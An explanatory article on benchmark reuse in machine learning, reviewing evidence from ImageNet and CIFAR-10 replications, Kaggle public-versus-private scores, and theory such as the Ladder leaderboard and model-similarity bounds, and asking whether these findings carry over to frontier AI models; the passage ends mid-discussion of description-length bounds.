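# Does the mild record of benchmark reuse in image classification carry over to frontier AI models?

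## What a benchmark score estimates and how it can mislead

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers on which researchers score competing models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the method to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge the projects it funded by how well their systems performed on data not used to build them. Benchmarks have since become the main way the field decides which ideas work, and company executives now quote their models' scores to shareholders.

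According to statistical theory, test data should be kept locked away, because a test loses its value once people have used it to build the thing being tested. In a 2025 essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and scored model after model against them for years. This did surprisingly little harm in image classification, the task of naming the object in a photograph. Tests on new images later showed that most of the measured progress was real. People disagree about whether the same holds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the disagreement is about what a score measures.

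### Training sets and test sets

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts of a benchmark: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, has all four. The problem is to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of spaniel. The training set contains 1,281,167 correctly labeled photographs, and training adjusts the model's internal numerical settings until its outputs match those labels. The test set contains photographs not used in training, and the usual metric is accuracy, the share of test photographs that the model labels correctly. The two sets are kept separate because a large enough model could get every training photograph right by memorizing the labels, which would not help it label new photographs.

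The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), considers three ways to run such a test. Organisers can publish the test images with their answers, publish only the images and grade what people send in, or publish nothing and run each entrant's software on the hidden images. The ImageNet organisers thought that public answers left too much room for tuning to the test, and that running everyone's software on up to 100,000 images was infeasible. After the first year they published the images and withheld the answers. But ImageNet also came with a "validation set" of 50,000 images whose answers were public, and most researchers used that as their test set. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does so because the real test labels are unavailable. Anyone could therefore score their models as often as they liked on the images behind most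 published ImageNet results.

Frontier models have no fixed training set of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous quantity of text and other material, much of it from the web. Post-training then adapts the model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts at a task. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an attempt by comparing the model's answer with a known one or by running its code. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

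The scale of a frontier model's training data is hard to compare with a million labelled photographs. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), that model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Some came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, some from OpenAI's earlier models, and some from professionals who wrote examples of their work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar mix of web pages, private datasets and machine-written text.

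The important change for benchmarks is that models no longer share the same training data. ImageNet researchers usually trained on the same photographs, so a better score normally meant a better method. A frontier developer chooses its own data and keeps most of it private, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the test questions or thousands of similar exercises. Hardt's essay compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may score higher by cramming more.

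### The score as an estimate

A benchmark score estimates a model's true accuracy, the score it would get on unlimited fresh questions of the same kind. The photographs in ImageNet's validation set, for example, represent all the photographs somebody might have collected in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this idea precise for language models by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

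The draw may be lucky or unlucky. The standard error measures how far a score would typically stray from the true accuracy if chance were the only thing at work. For a model with accuracy $p$ on a test of $n$ independent questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each question behaves like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average over $n$ questions has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For a model that gets 80% right, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, and the standard error is 0.18 percentage points on 50,000 questions, the size of ImageNet's validation set, and 1.8 points on 500 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, or 3.5 points on the smaller test and 0.35 on the larger. Many language-model tests have fewer than 500 questions. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164, which gives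 a standard error of 3.1 points at the same accuracy.

Comparing two models is harder than measuring one, since both scores carry error. If two models each score near 80% on 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, and the margin of error on their difference is about 2.2 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, similarly warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the margin in this example shrinks to about 1.6 points, and a two-point lead can be distinguished from luck.

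The simple formula can also understate the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this using real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34.

We can be quite sure of a model's score on one fixed list of questions and much less sure of its true accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, calls these quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and estimates both for 22 frontier language models. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

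### Chance, tuning, different questions and leaked answers

Of these problems, a standard error accounts only for chance. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score is a sound estimate of true accuracy only if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are independent draws from one population, and there are enough questions. A test with 50,000 questions easily meets the last condition but may still fail the others.

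Adaptive overfitting is the score inflation that arises when developers choose or tune models in response to earlier scores on the same test, so that the models are no longer independent of the test. Suppose a developer trains 100 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores them all on the same 500 questions. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 84.5% on average, through luck alone. If the developer keeps that variant and reports its score, the result overstates its accuracy by about 4.5 points, even though nobody cheated and no test question entered the training data. On 50,000 questions, the same procedure would add less than half a point. Real variants tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation, but developers also build each round of variants on the best of the previous round, so the inflation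 can accumulate.

Contamination breaks the independence more directly, because test questions or answers, exact or reworded, get into the training data. The model may then recall memorised answers instead of solving the problems. Contamination can inflate scores more than adaptive overfitting can, because it can expose the model to every answer, while adaptive overfitting gives the developer only a score from each run.

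A distribution gap is the change in score that appears when a new test set is harder, easier or otherwise different from the old one. It has nothing to do with misuse of the test. Such differences arise even when people try hard to prevent them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, by following the original procedures step by step, but still found the originals "astonishingly hard to replicate". Details such as how strictly they screened out doubtful photographs had a large effect on the scores.

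### Splitting up a drop in score

The obvious check on an old test is to write a new one and see whether scores fall. Recht and colleagues show why the result needs care. Let $A_S$ be a model's score on the old test and $A_{S'}$ its score on the new one, and let $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ be its true accuracies on the two kinds of question. The paper works with error rates, but the same identity holds for accuracies:

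$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score overstates true accuracy on questions of the old kind. It includes ordinary luck on the old test and contamination, since Recht and colleagues treat training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptivity. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of question. The sampling gap, which the paper calls the "generalization gap", is luck on the new test. No model was built with the new test in view, so this gap comes from chance alone and its likely size is easy to calculate. With 10,000 new images, the 95% margin is at most one percentage point.

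Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one. Chance accounts for about one point of the gap. The rest could be inflation, if the model's true accuracy on old-style questions, $A_D$, was only about 70%. It could also be difficulty, if $A_D$ is 80% and the new questions are harder. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing $A_D$, which nobody can measure without untouched questions from the original source.

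Recht and colleagues tested many models from different years. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost more on the new test than earlier ones. They lost less, which suggests that harder images were the main cause of the drop. This inference depends on exposure to the test having grown over time. Inflation that raised every model's score by the same amount would look the same as a harder test.

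### Scores, rankings and progress

A benchmark can give inaccurate scores and still show correctly which of two models is better. It can also rank the leading models incorrectly and still show that models have improved over the years. The invented figures below give three models' scores on an old test, followed by three possible outcomes of a fresh test.

| Model | Old test | Fresh test: harder questions | Fresh test: leaders swap | Fresh test: no real gain |
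|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 70% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Middle | 75% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| Newest | 80% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

With harder questions, every score drops by ten points or more, but the order is unchanged and the newest model's lead over the oldest grows from 10 points to 12. Anyone who picked the top model on the old leaderboard still picked the best one. Where the leaders swap, the two newer models still beat the oldest, so there was progress, though less than on the old test. Anyone who chose between the top two by their old scores chose the weaker model. In the last column, ten points of apparent progress disappear, and the work behind them taught developers little beyond how to answer one set of questions.

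When researchers describe the reuse of image benchmarks as benign or mild, they mean roughly what the harder-questions column describes, that rankings and progress survived. They do not mean that the published accuracies were right. Hardt's essay goes as far as calling rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracies rarely carry over even between similar datasets, while the order of models often does.

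How useful a reliable ranking is depends on the decision being made. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs only the ranking, but a hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to read scans needs the score itself, because even the top-ranked model may make too many mistakes. Rankings of frontier models have a further weakness because they often combine results from many different tasks. Hardt notes that adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this type can change the order of the top models, even though those models are the same as before.

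## What the image-classification and Kaggle studies found

By 2018, researchers had been tuning models against the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 for almost ten years. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to a count Hardt cites in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues ran 30 models on about 2,000 new images. Most of the deep networks lost between 4 and 10 points of accuracy, but the best model's lead over a ResNet, a standard network design, grew from 4 points on the original images to 8 on the new ones. In 2019, the same team tested more models and repeated the experiment on ImageNet.

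### New images for old tests

CIFAR-10's creators picked their images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and chose 2,000 new images from the same keywords in nearly the same proportions. The most common keyword for CIFAR-10 airplanes is "stealth bomber", for example, so a new set full of airliners would not have been a comparable test. One author selected candidates under the original labelling instructions, and a second removed doubtful ones. The team also removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images and ran no model on the new set until it was complete.

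For ImageNet, the researchers returned to the photo site Flickr and collected new pictures from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at grids of 48 pictures and marked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it is its "selection frequency". The researchers mixed original ImageNet pictures into the grids to learn how often workers marked those, then chose ten new pictures per class with a matching spread of selection frequencies, 10,000 in all.

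Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A few of the results:

| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (pre-deep-learning method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
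| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The drops were large. On the easier "top-5" measure, which counts a model as correct if any of its five guesses is the right label, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st and AlexNet 64th on both sets of images. PNASNet slipped from first to third and a close relative rose from fourth to first, but less than half a point had separated them on the old images.

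To see whether later models gained less on the fresh images than on the old ones, the sign of growing overfitting, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of results:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

Both slopes are above 1, with 95% intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so gains on the old images tended to come with larger gains on the new ones. From AlexNet to PNASNet, for example, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones.

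A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a harder test can produce one by itself. Strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test, and harder questions spread them out. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct label depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy is

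$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose the new images are harder by some fixed amount and otherwise the same. On CIFAR-10, the fall of the random-features model from 85.6% to 73.1% tells us how much harder. The formula then predicts 95.5% for the best model, which is exactly what it scored. So a uniformly harder test accounts for the CIFAR-10 slope, with no sign of overfitting that grew over the years. The same calculation from AlexNet's drop predicts 73.7% for PNASNet, which scored 72.2%. The missing point and a half could come from a wider spread of difficulty in the new pictures, from chance, or from a little overfitting.

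### Three correct test sets, 14 points apart

Recht and colleagues also showed that the choice of pictures easily changes the scores. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three by hand. The sets differ only in how strongly the workers had to agree.

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
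|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point gap between the first and last sets is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the main type of image model at the time) developed after AlexNet. Nobody had tuned a model on any of these pictures. Agreement among workers probably matters so much because many ImageNet pictures are ambiguous. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of them have more than one plausible label.

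The evidence that the new images are harder is less direct for CIFAR-10. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models, and on average they did no worse on the new ones than on the old. A network trained to tell old images from new was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Recht and colleagues favour a difference in difficulty largely because the other explanations they tested had effects too small to account for the drop in accuracy. For example, about 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images are near-copies of training images, a mild form of contamination, but this explains less than one percentage point of the drop.

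### A statistical error behind most of the ImageNet drop

The results in the table above are puzzling because the new test should have been no harder. Workers had marked the original pictures slightly less often (0.71) than the matched new ones (0.73). *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to the small number of workers per picture.

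The matching of pictures went wrong because the Flickr pool contained many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already screened theirs. A Flickr picture that nine of ten workers marked was therefore more likely to owe that result to luck than an ImageNet picture with the same result. The same thing happens if you flip a large number of fair coins ten times each and keep only those that land heads every time. Their results match those of two-headed coins, but about half of their next ten flips will come up tails.

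Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The workers marked the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new test was harder. Correcting for this difference explained 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The researchers could not tell whether the remainder came from other differences between the pictures or from adaptive overfitting. They suspect that their correction is incomplete because it ignores differences in how lenient workers are.

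After the correction, tuning could have inflated ImageNet scores by only a few points, unless the new pictures are easier in some other way. But the correction also lowers the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the evidence no longer shows that later models gained more on new pictures than on old ones, only that they gained about the same. At the bottom of that range, a slope of 0.92, about two of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would be illusory.

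### Rankings on unrelated pictures

Researchers might also have found model designs that work well on ImageNet but on little else. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* with a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could. It is the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but shares no classes with ImageNet. Software chose the pictures from a web crawl by their captions, and no person checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known designs on the dataset from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, with the same limited tuning budget for each.

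All nine designs, retrained on ImageNot, finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each score by AlexNet's, the improvements on the two datasets lay almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.01. Because the models were retrained, nothing they had learned from ImageNet's pictures could help them. If the designs had done well on ImageNet by luck, there would be little reason for them to finish in the same order on ImageNot.

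Nine designs is a small sample, and Salaudeen and Hardt chose them for their influence, so all had already proved useful to other people. The result is weaker evidence about the hundreds of small improvements in between, where luck could more easily decide the order. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which ImageNet rankings matched rankings on some smaller and older datasets less closely, although the correlation was still strong.

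Models' accuracies carry over to new datasets much less well than their rankings do. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching captions alone, and models trained on ImageNet were much less accurate on this new version. They attribute this to ImageNet's creators having looked at the pictures when choosing them, which favours stereotypical examples of each class.

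### Inflation shared by every model

All of this evidence comes from comparing models with one another, so it cannot rule out inflation that raised every score equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Ruling that out would take unused examples from the original source.

Recht and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10's official test images into the training data, held out a different 10,000 images, and retrained three models. They did this with five different held-out sets. If years of tuning had inflated scores on the official test images, the models should have scored lower on the held-out ones. One model scored 93.6% on the official images and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out sets, and the other two scored slightly better on every held-out set than on the official one. This is good evidence against large inflation shared across models. It is imperfect because researchers had also been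 developing models on the other images for years.

MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits, allows a check closer to the ideal. Its creators assembled 60,000 test digits, but only 10,000 became the official test set and the rest were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000. Engstrom and colleagues count this among the replications that attributed lower scores to changes in the data and reported no adaptive overfitting.

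### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, has run the needed experiment many times. It normally splits each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for every example without knowing which part it belongs to. During the competition they see only their public score, and the private score decides the winner. Because the split is random, neither part should be harder, so the public score minus the private score directly estimates inflation, including any that all entrants share.

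Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, which they analyzed in three increasingly strict ways.

In 33 of the 34 Kaggle competitions, public and private scores across all submissions rose together and stayed close to equal. The trend showed no sign of levelling off in the busiest competition, which had 35,247 submissions.

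They then kept only the top 10% of submissions by public score, where tuning to the public examples should be most visible. In two of the four busiest competitions the scores still matched. In a third, on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about one point too high. In the fourth, on speech recognition, they were about one point too low, which overfitting cannot explain.

Finally, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. Many gaps were too large for chance. They were least surprising for each team's first submission and most surprising for the top 10%, as tuning would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, although many entrants use the same software, and with 200,000 test examples even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some competitions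 had mild overfitting, typically less than one point.

Many Kaggle entrants have nearly equal scores and swap places by chance, so the researchers did not study rankings. The Kaggle evidence is therefore strongest on the accuracy of scores, which is where the ImageNet evidence is weakest.

### The competitions that did not fit

In five of the 34 accuracy competitions, average public scores were well above private ones. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, for different reasons.

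- The largest gap came from a competition on detecting the surface under a robot. Its organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random, so the two parts contained different kinds of example.
- Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the test carried much less information than its size suggests.
- A third had a public test set of 90 examples. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on 90 examples is 4.2 points.
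- The last two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples, so the final scores were themselves unreliable.

Small test sets also make it easier for entrants to work out which examples are public. Another reason Roelofs and colleagues do not count these competitions as cases of adaptive overfitting is that the gap shrank among the very best submissions.

Excluding the robot competition is clearly right, because its gap comes from different data rather than reuse. Excluding the 90-example test is harder to justify, because picking the best of many attempts inflates scores most on small tests. Without the small tests, the reassuring result covers only large tests with a random split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, about 60 times the size of HumanEval.

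### Tuning every model on the test set

The Kaggle and ImageNet studies examined tests that people had reused in the ordinary course of their work. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to its errors, and the usual advice is to choose them on separate validation data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose them on the test set instead.

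Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using eight designs on each of five benchmarks. For each design on each benchmark, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then picked the model that did best on the validation data and the one that did best on the test data. They measured inflation as the difference between the two models' test scores. They repeated this 30 times with newly drawn splits of the data.

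| Benchmark | Task | Examples in total | Average inflation, by design | Order of the eight designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | Unchanged |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | One neighbouring pair swaps |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | One neighbouring pair swaps |
| MNIST-1D | Simplified digits | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | Unchanged |
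| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | Unchanged |

This is the shared inflation that Recht and colleagues could not rule out, in which scores rise but the ranking stays almost the same. The largest dataset shows the least inflation and the smallest shows the most. On CIFAR-10 it is a fraction of a point, which fits the earlier finding that the official test images were no easier than the rest.

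The order is stable partly because the results are averaged over 30 repetitions. Within a single repetition, tuning on the test set changed the order of between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs, depending on the benchmark. Two repetitions without test-set tuning differed from each other by more than that.

Rankings stayed stable despite reuse of the test set because every competitor reused it to the same degree. They were much less stable when the tuning was unequal. When Fregonara and colleagues compared a design tuned on the test set with rivals tuned only on validation data, 18 of the 40 entries in the table's rankings overtook a design that had beaten them when both were tuned the same way.

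Random search is also a mild kind of reuse, because no combination of settings depended on how earlier ones had scored. ImageNet researchers, by contrast, built new models on whatever had scored well. Fregonara and colleagues note that this kind of step-by-step tuning could produce more inflation than they measured.

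## Why reuse did so little harm in those studies

Reusing the test sets seems to have inflated scores on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and most of the Kaggle competitions by a few points at most. In theory, it could have inflated them far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone with no skill at the task could climb a leaderboard using only the scores it returns.

### A high score from random guesses

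Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers, and the leaderboard returns a score for every submission. The attack has four steps.

1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
2. Submit them all. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and luck typically moves its score half a point up or down.
3. Throw away the sheets that scored below 50%.
4. On each question, take the answer that most of the remaining sheets give, and submit the result.

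The 500 or so remaining sheets score about 50.4% on average, so their answers are right slightly more often than wrong. This makes little difference in a single sheet, but it adds up over 500 votes, and the final submission scores about 57%. The attacker can also use the discarded sheets, because reversing every answer on a sheet that scored 49.6% raises its score to 50.4%. A vote over all 1,000 sheets scores about 60%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because its answers to fresh questions are random guesses.

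Simply picking the best of the 1,000 sheets would give a score of about 51.6%. The attack does much better because it uses a little information from every score. For $k$ submissions on $n$ questions, the version with reversed sheets gains roughly

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as the gain is small. With 4,000 submissions the vote would score about 69%, while the best single sheet would still score only 51.8%.

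Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random answers, 4,000 of which counted towards a public leaderboard that reported scores as Kaggle does. The public score improved steadily with more submissions, but accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

### Counting the models a developer could have reached

If a developer chooses $k$ models before seeing any scores, the standard guarantee is reassuring. The probability that at least one of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

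$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

If 1,000 models are tested on 10,000 questions, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 2.3 points of the model's true accuracy. For a million models the margin is only 3.0 points, because it grows with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, where $k$ is the number of models and $n$ is the number of questions.

This guarantee doesn't cover the majority vote, because nobody chose it in advance. Different scores would have produced a different vote, so the calculation has to cover every model the developer might have ended up with. A score on $n$ questions can take $n+1$ values, so $k$ rounds of feedback can lead to as many as $(n+1)^k$ models. The logarithm of that number is about $k\log n$, which weakens the guarantee to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The attack shows that errors of this size can occur.

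The study of such problems is called adaptive data analysis, and it applies well beyond machine learning. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes adaptive choices as one of the main explanations for false research findings. Organisers can improve the worst-case rate to roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ by adding random noise to the scores they release. But Blum and Hardt cite a proof that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen models.

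The worst-case guarantee allows almost any amount of score inflation for a test reused as heavily as CIFAR-10. According to most explanations of the mild record, real developers could have ended up with far fewer different models than the worst case assumes.

### Responding only to new records

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals much less information. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats that best score, and the developer learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

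With a margin of one percentage point, the record can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. This limits the number of different histories a developer could have seen, and so the number of models those histories could have led to. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the reported record is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

even against a developer who is trying to cheat. The number of submissions now enters only through its logarithm. In exchange, the Ladder promises an accurate score only for the best model so far, and not for every submission.

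The majority-vote attack fails against the Ladder because random guesses rarely beat the best score so far. Of 1,000 coin-toss answer sheets, only about seven would beat all the earlier ones, even if any improvement counted, and seven votes are too few to help much. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the inflation was no larger than you would expect from picking the best of the random sheets.

Honest competitors lose little under these rules. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

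Researchers may have behaved as if ImageNet used the Ladder, although it did not. If they only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, and ignore the exact scores of models that don't, they get the same protection. Blum and Hardt suggest this as a possible explanation but give no data on how researchers behave. It seems plausible for a field organised around beating the state of the art, but less so for a developer who studies every small rise and fall in the score to decide what to try next.

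The protection also depends on how many separate records people are trying to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a participant has several accounts, each with its own record, the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that judging submissions on several criteria can have a similar effect, because a submission then has more ways to be the best at something.

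### Models that make the same mistakes

Picking the best of 100 models inflates the score less if the models are nearly identical, because they are then lucky or unlucky on the same questions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar real models are by comparing every pair of the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected. It counted two models as agreeing on an image if both labeled it correctly or both got it wrong.

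The average pair of models agreed on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on another 4.7%, so about a third of the test had no effect on the differences between their scores. For two equally accurate models, raising agreement from 62% to 85% reduces the typical gap in scores due to chance from 0.28 percentage points to 0.17.

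Similarity also increases the number of models that researchers can safely test. Suppose they want at most a 5% chance that any score is off by more than a percentage point. By the standard calculation, they can test about 257,000 models with 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images. Accounting for similarity raises this number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues get a limit of about 100 million by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Those mistakes are not exactly independent, since models make similar ones on hard images too, but Mania and colleagues argue that this extra similarity would probably raise the limit further.

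The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, including among models from an automated search that uses earlier results to choose which network designs to try next. The search's 20 top-ranked designs had an average accuracy of 96.9%, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 97.6% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent.

The limits of 257,000 and 100 million are less decisive than they look because they apply to models chosen in advance. The main worry was always models chosen step by step, in response to earlier scores. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for those, but it holds only if all the models a developer might have built are similar to one another, including those the developer would have tried only if earlier scores had been different. Nobody can observe all of these models, though the automated search suggests that they would be similar.

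Similarity still leaves room for progress, because two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points. Mania and colleagues leave open why image models are so similar and whether models for other tasks are too.

### Many possible answers

The majority-vote attack is strongest on yes/no questions, where ruling out one answer reveals the other. ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If an attacker submits 1,000 random answer sheets, each image gets about one vote for each class, including the correct one, so the majority vote gives almost no information about which class is correct.

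Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that this protection is general. With $m$ equally likely classes, no attack can gain more than about

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{nm}},\ \frac{k\log n}{n}\right\}$$

over random guessing, ignoring constants. While the first term is the larger one, achieving a given inflation takes at least about $m$ times as many submissions as the square-root rate for yes/no questions would suggest. In their simulations the number of submissions grew slightly faster than the number of classes.

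The theorem assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the answers, but a real developer already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues therefore gave their attack the outputs of a network with 75.1% accuracy on ImageNet and allowed it 5,200 submissions.

| How the attack used the network | Gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Treated the network's scores for each class as starting odds | 0.42 points |
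| Also changed only the 10,000 least certain images | 1.44 points |
| Also chose only between the network's top two guesses | 3.0 points |

A deliberate attack with thousands of submissions gained only three points, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do this by accident. But the attack worked better when the task was closer to a yes/no test. The protection therefore depends on how many answers remain plausible given a good model's predictions, which may be far fewer than the number of classes. Having many classes also cannot explain the whole record, since CIFAR-10 has only ten and its scores held up well too.

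### Recipes that fit in a few hundred bits

A trained network contains far too many numbers for the counting argument to be useful if every setting of those numbers counts as a separate model. But researchers choose only the training recipe, and training on the shared data then sets the numbers. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) therefore counts recipes. If a recipe can be described in $b$ bits, there are at most about $2^b$ possible recipes, and the inflation is at most of the order of $\sqrt{b/n}$.

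The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created, and who knows everything discovered by then but nothing discovered since. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for this referee, because momentum is an older technique. But a description that includes Batch Normalization has to spell out the technique, because researchers invented it later and may have adopted it because it raised scores on tests like ImageNet.

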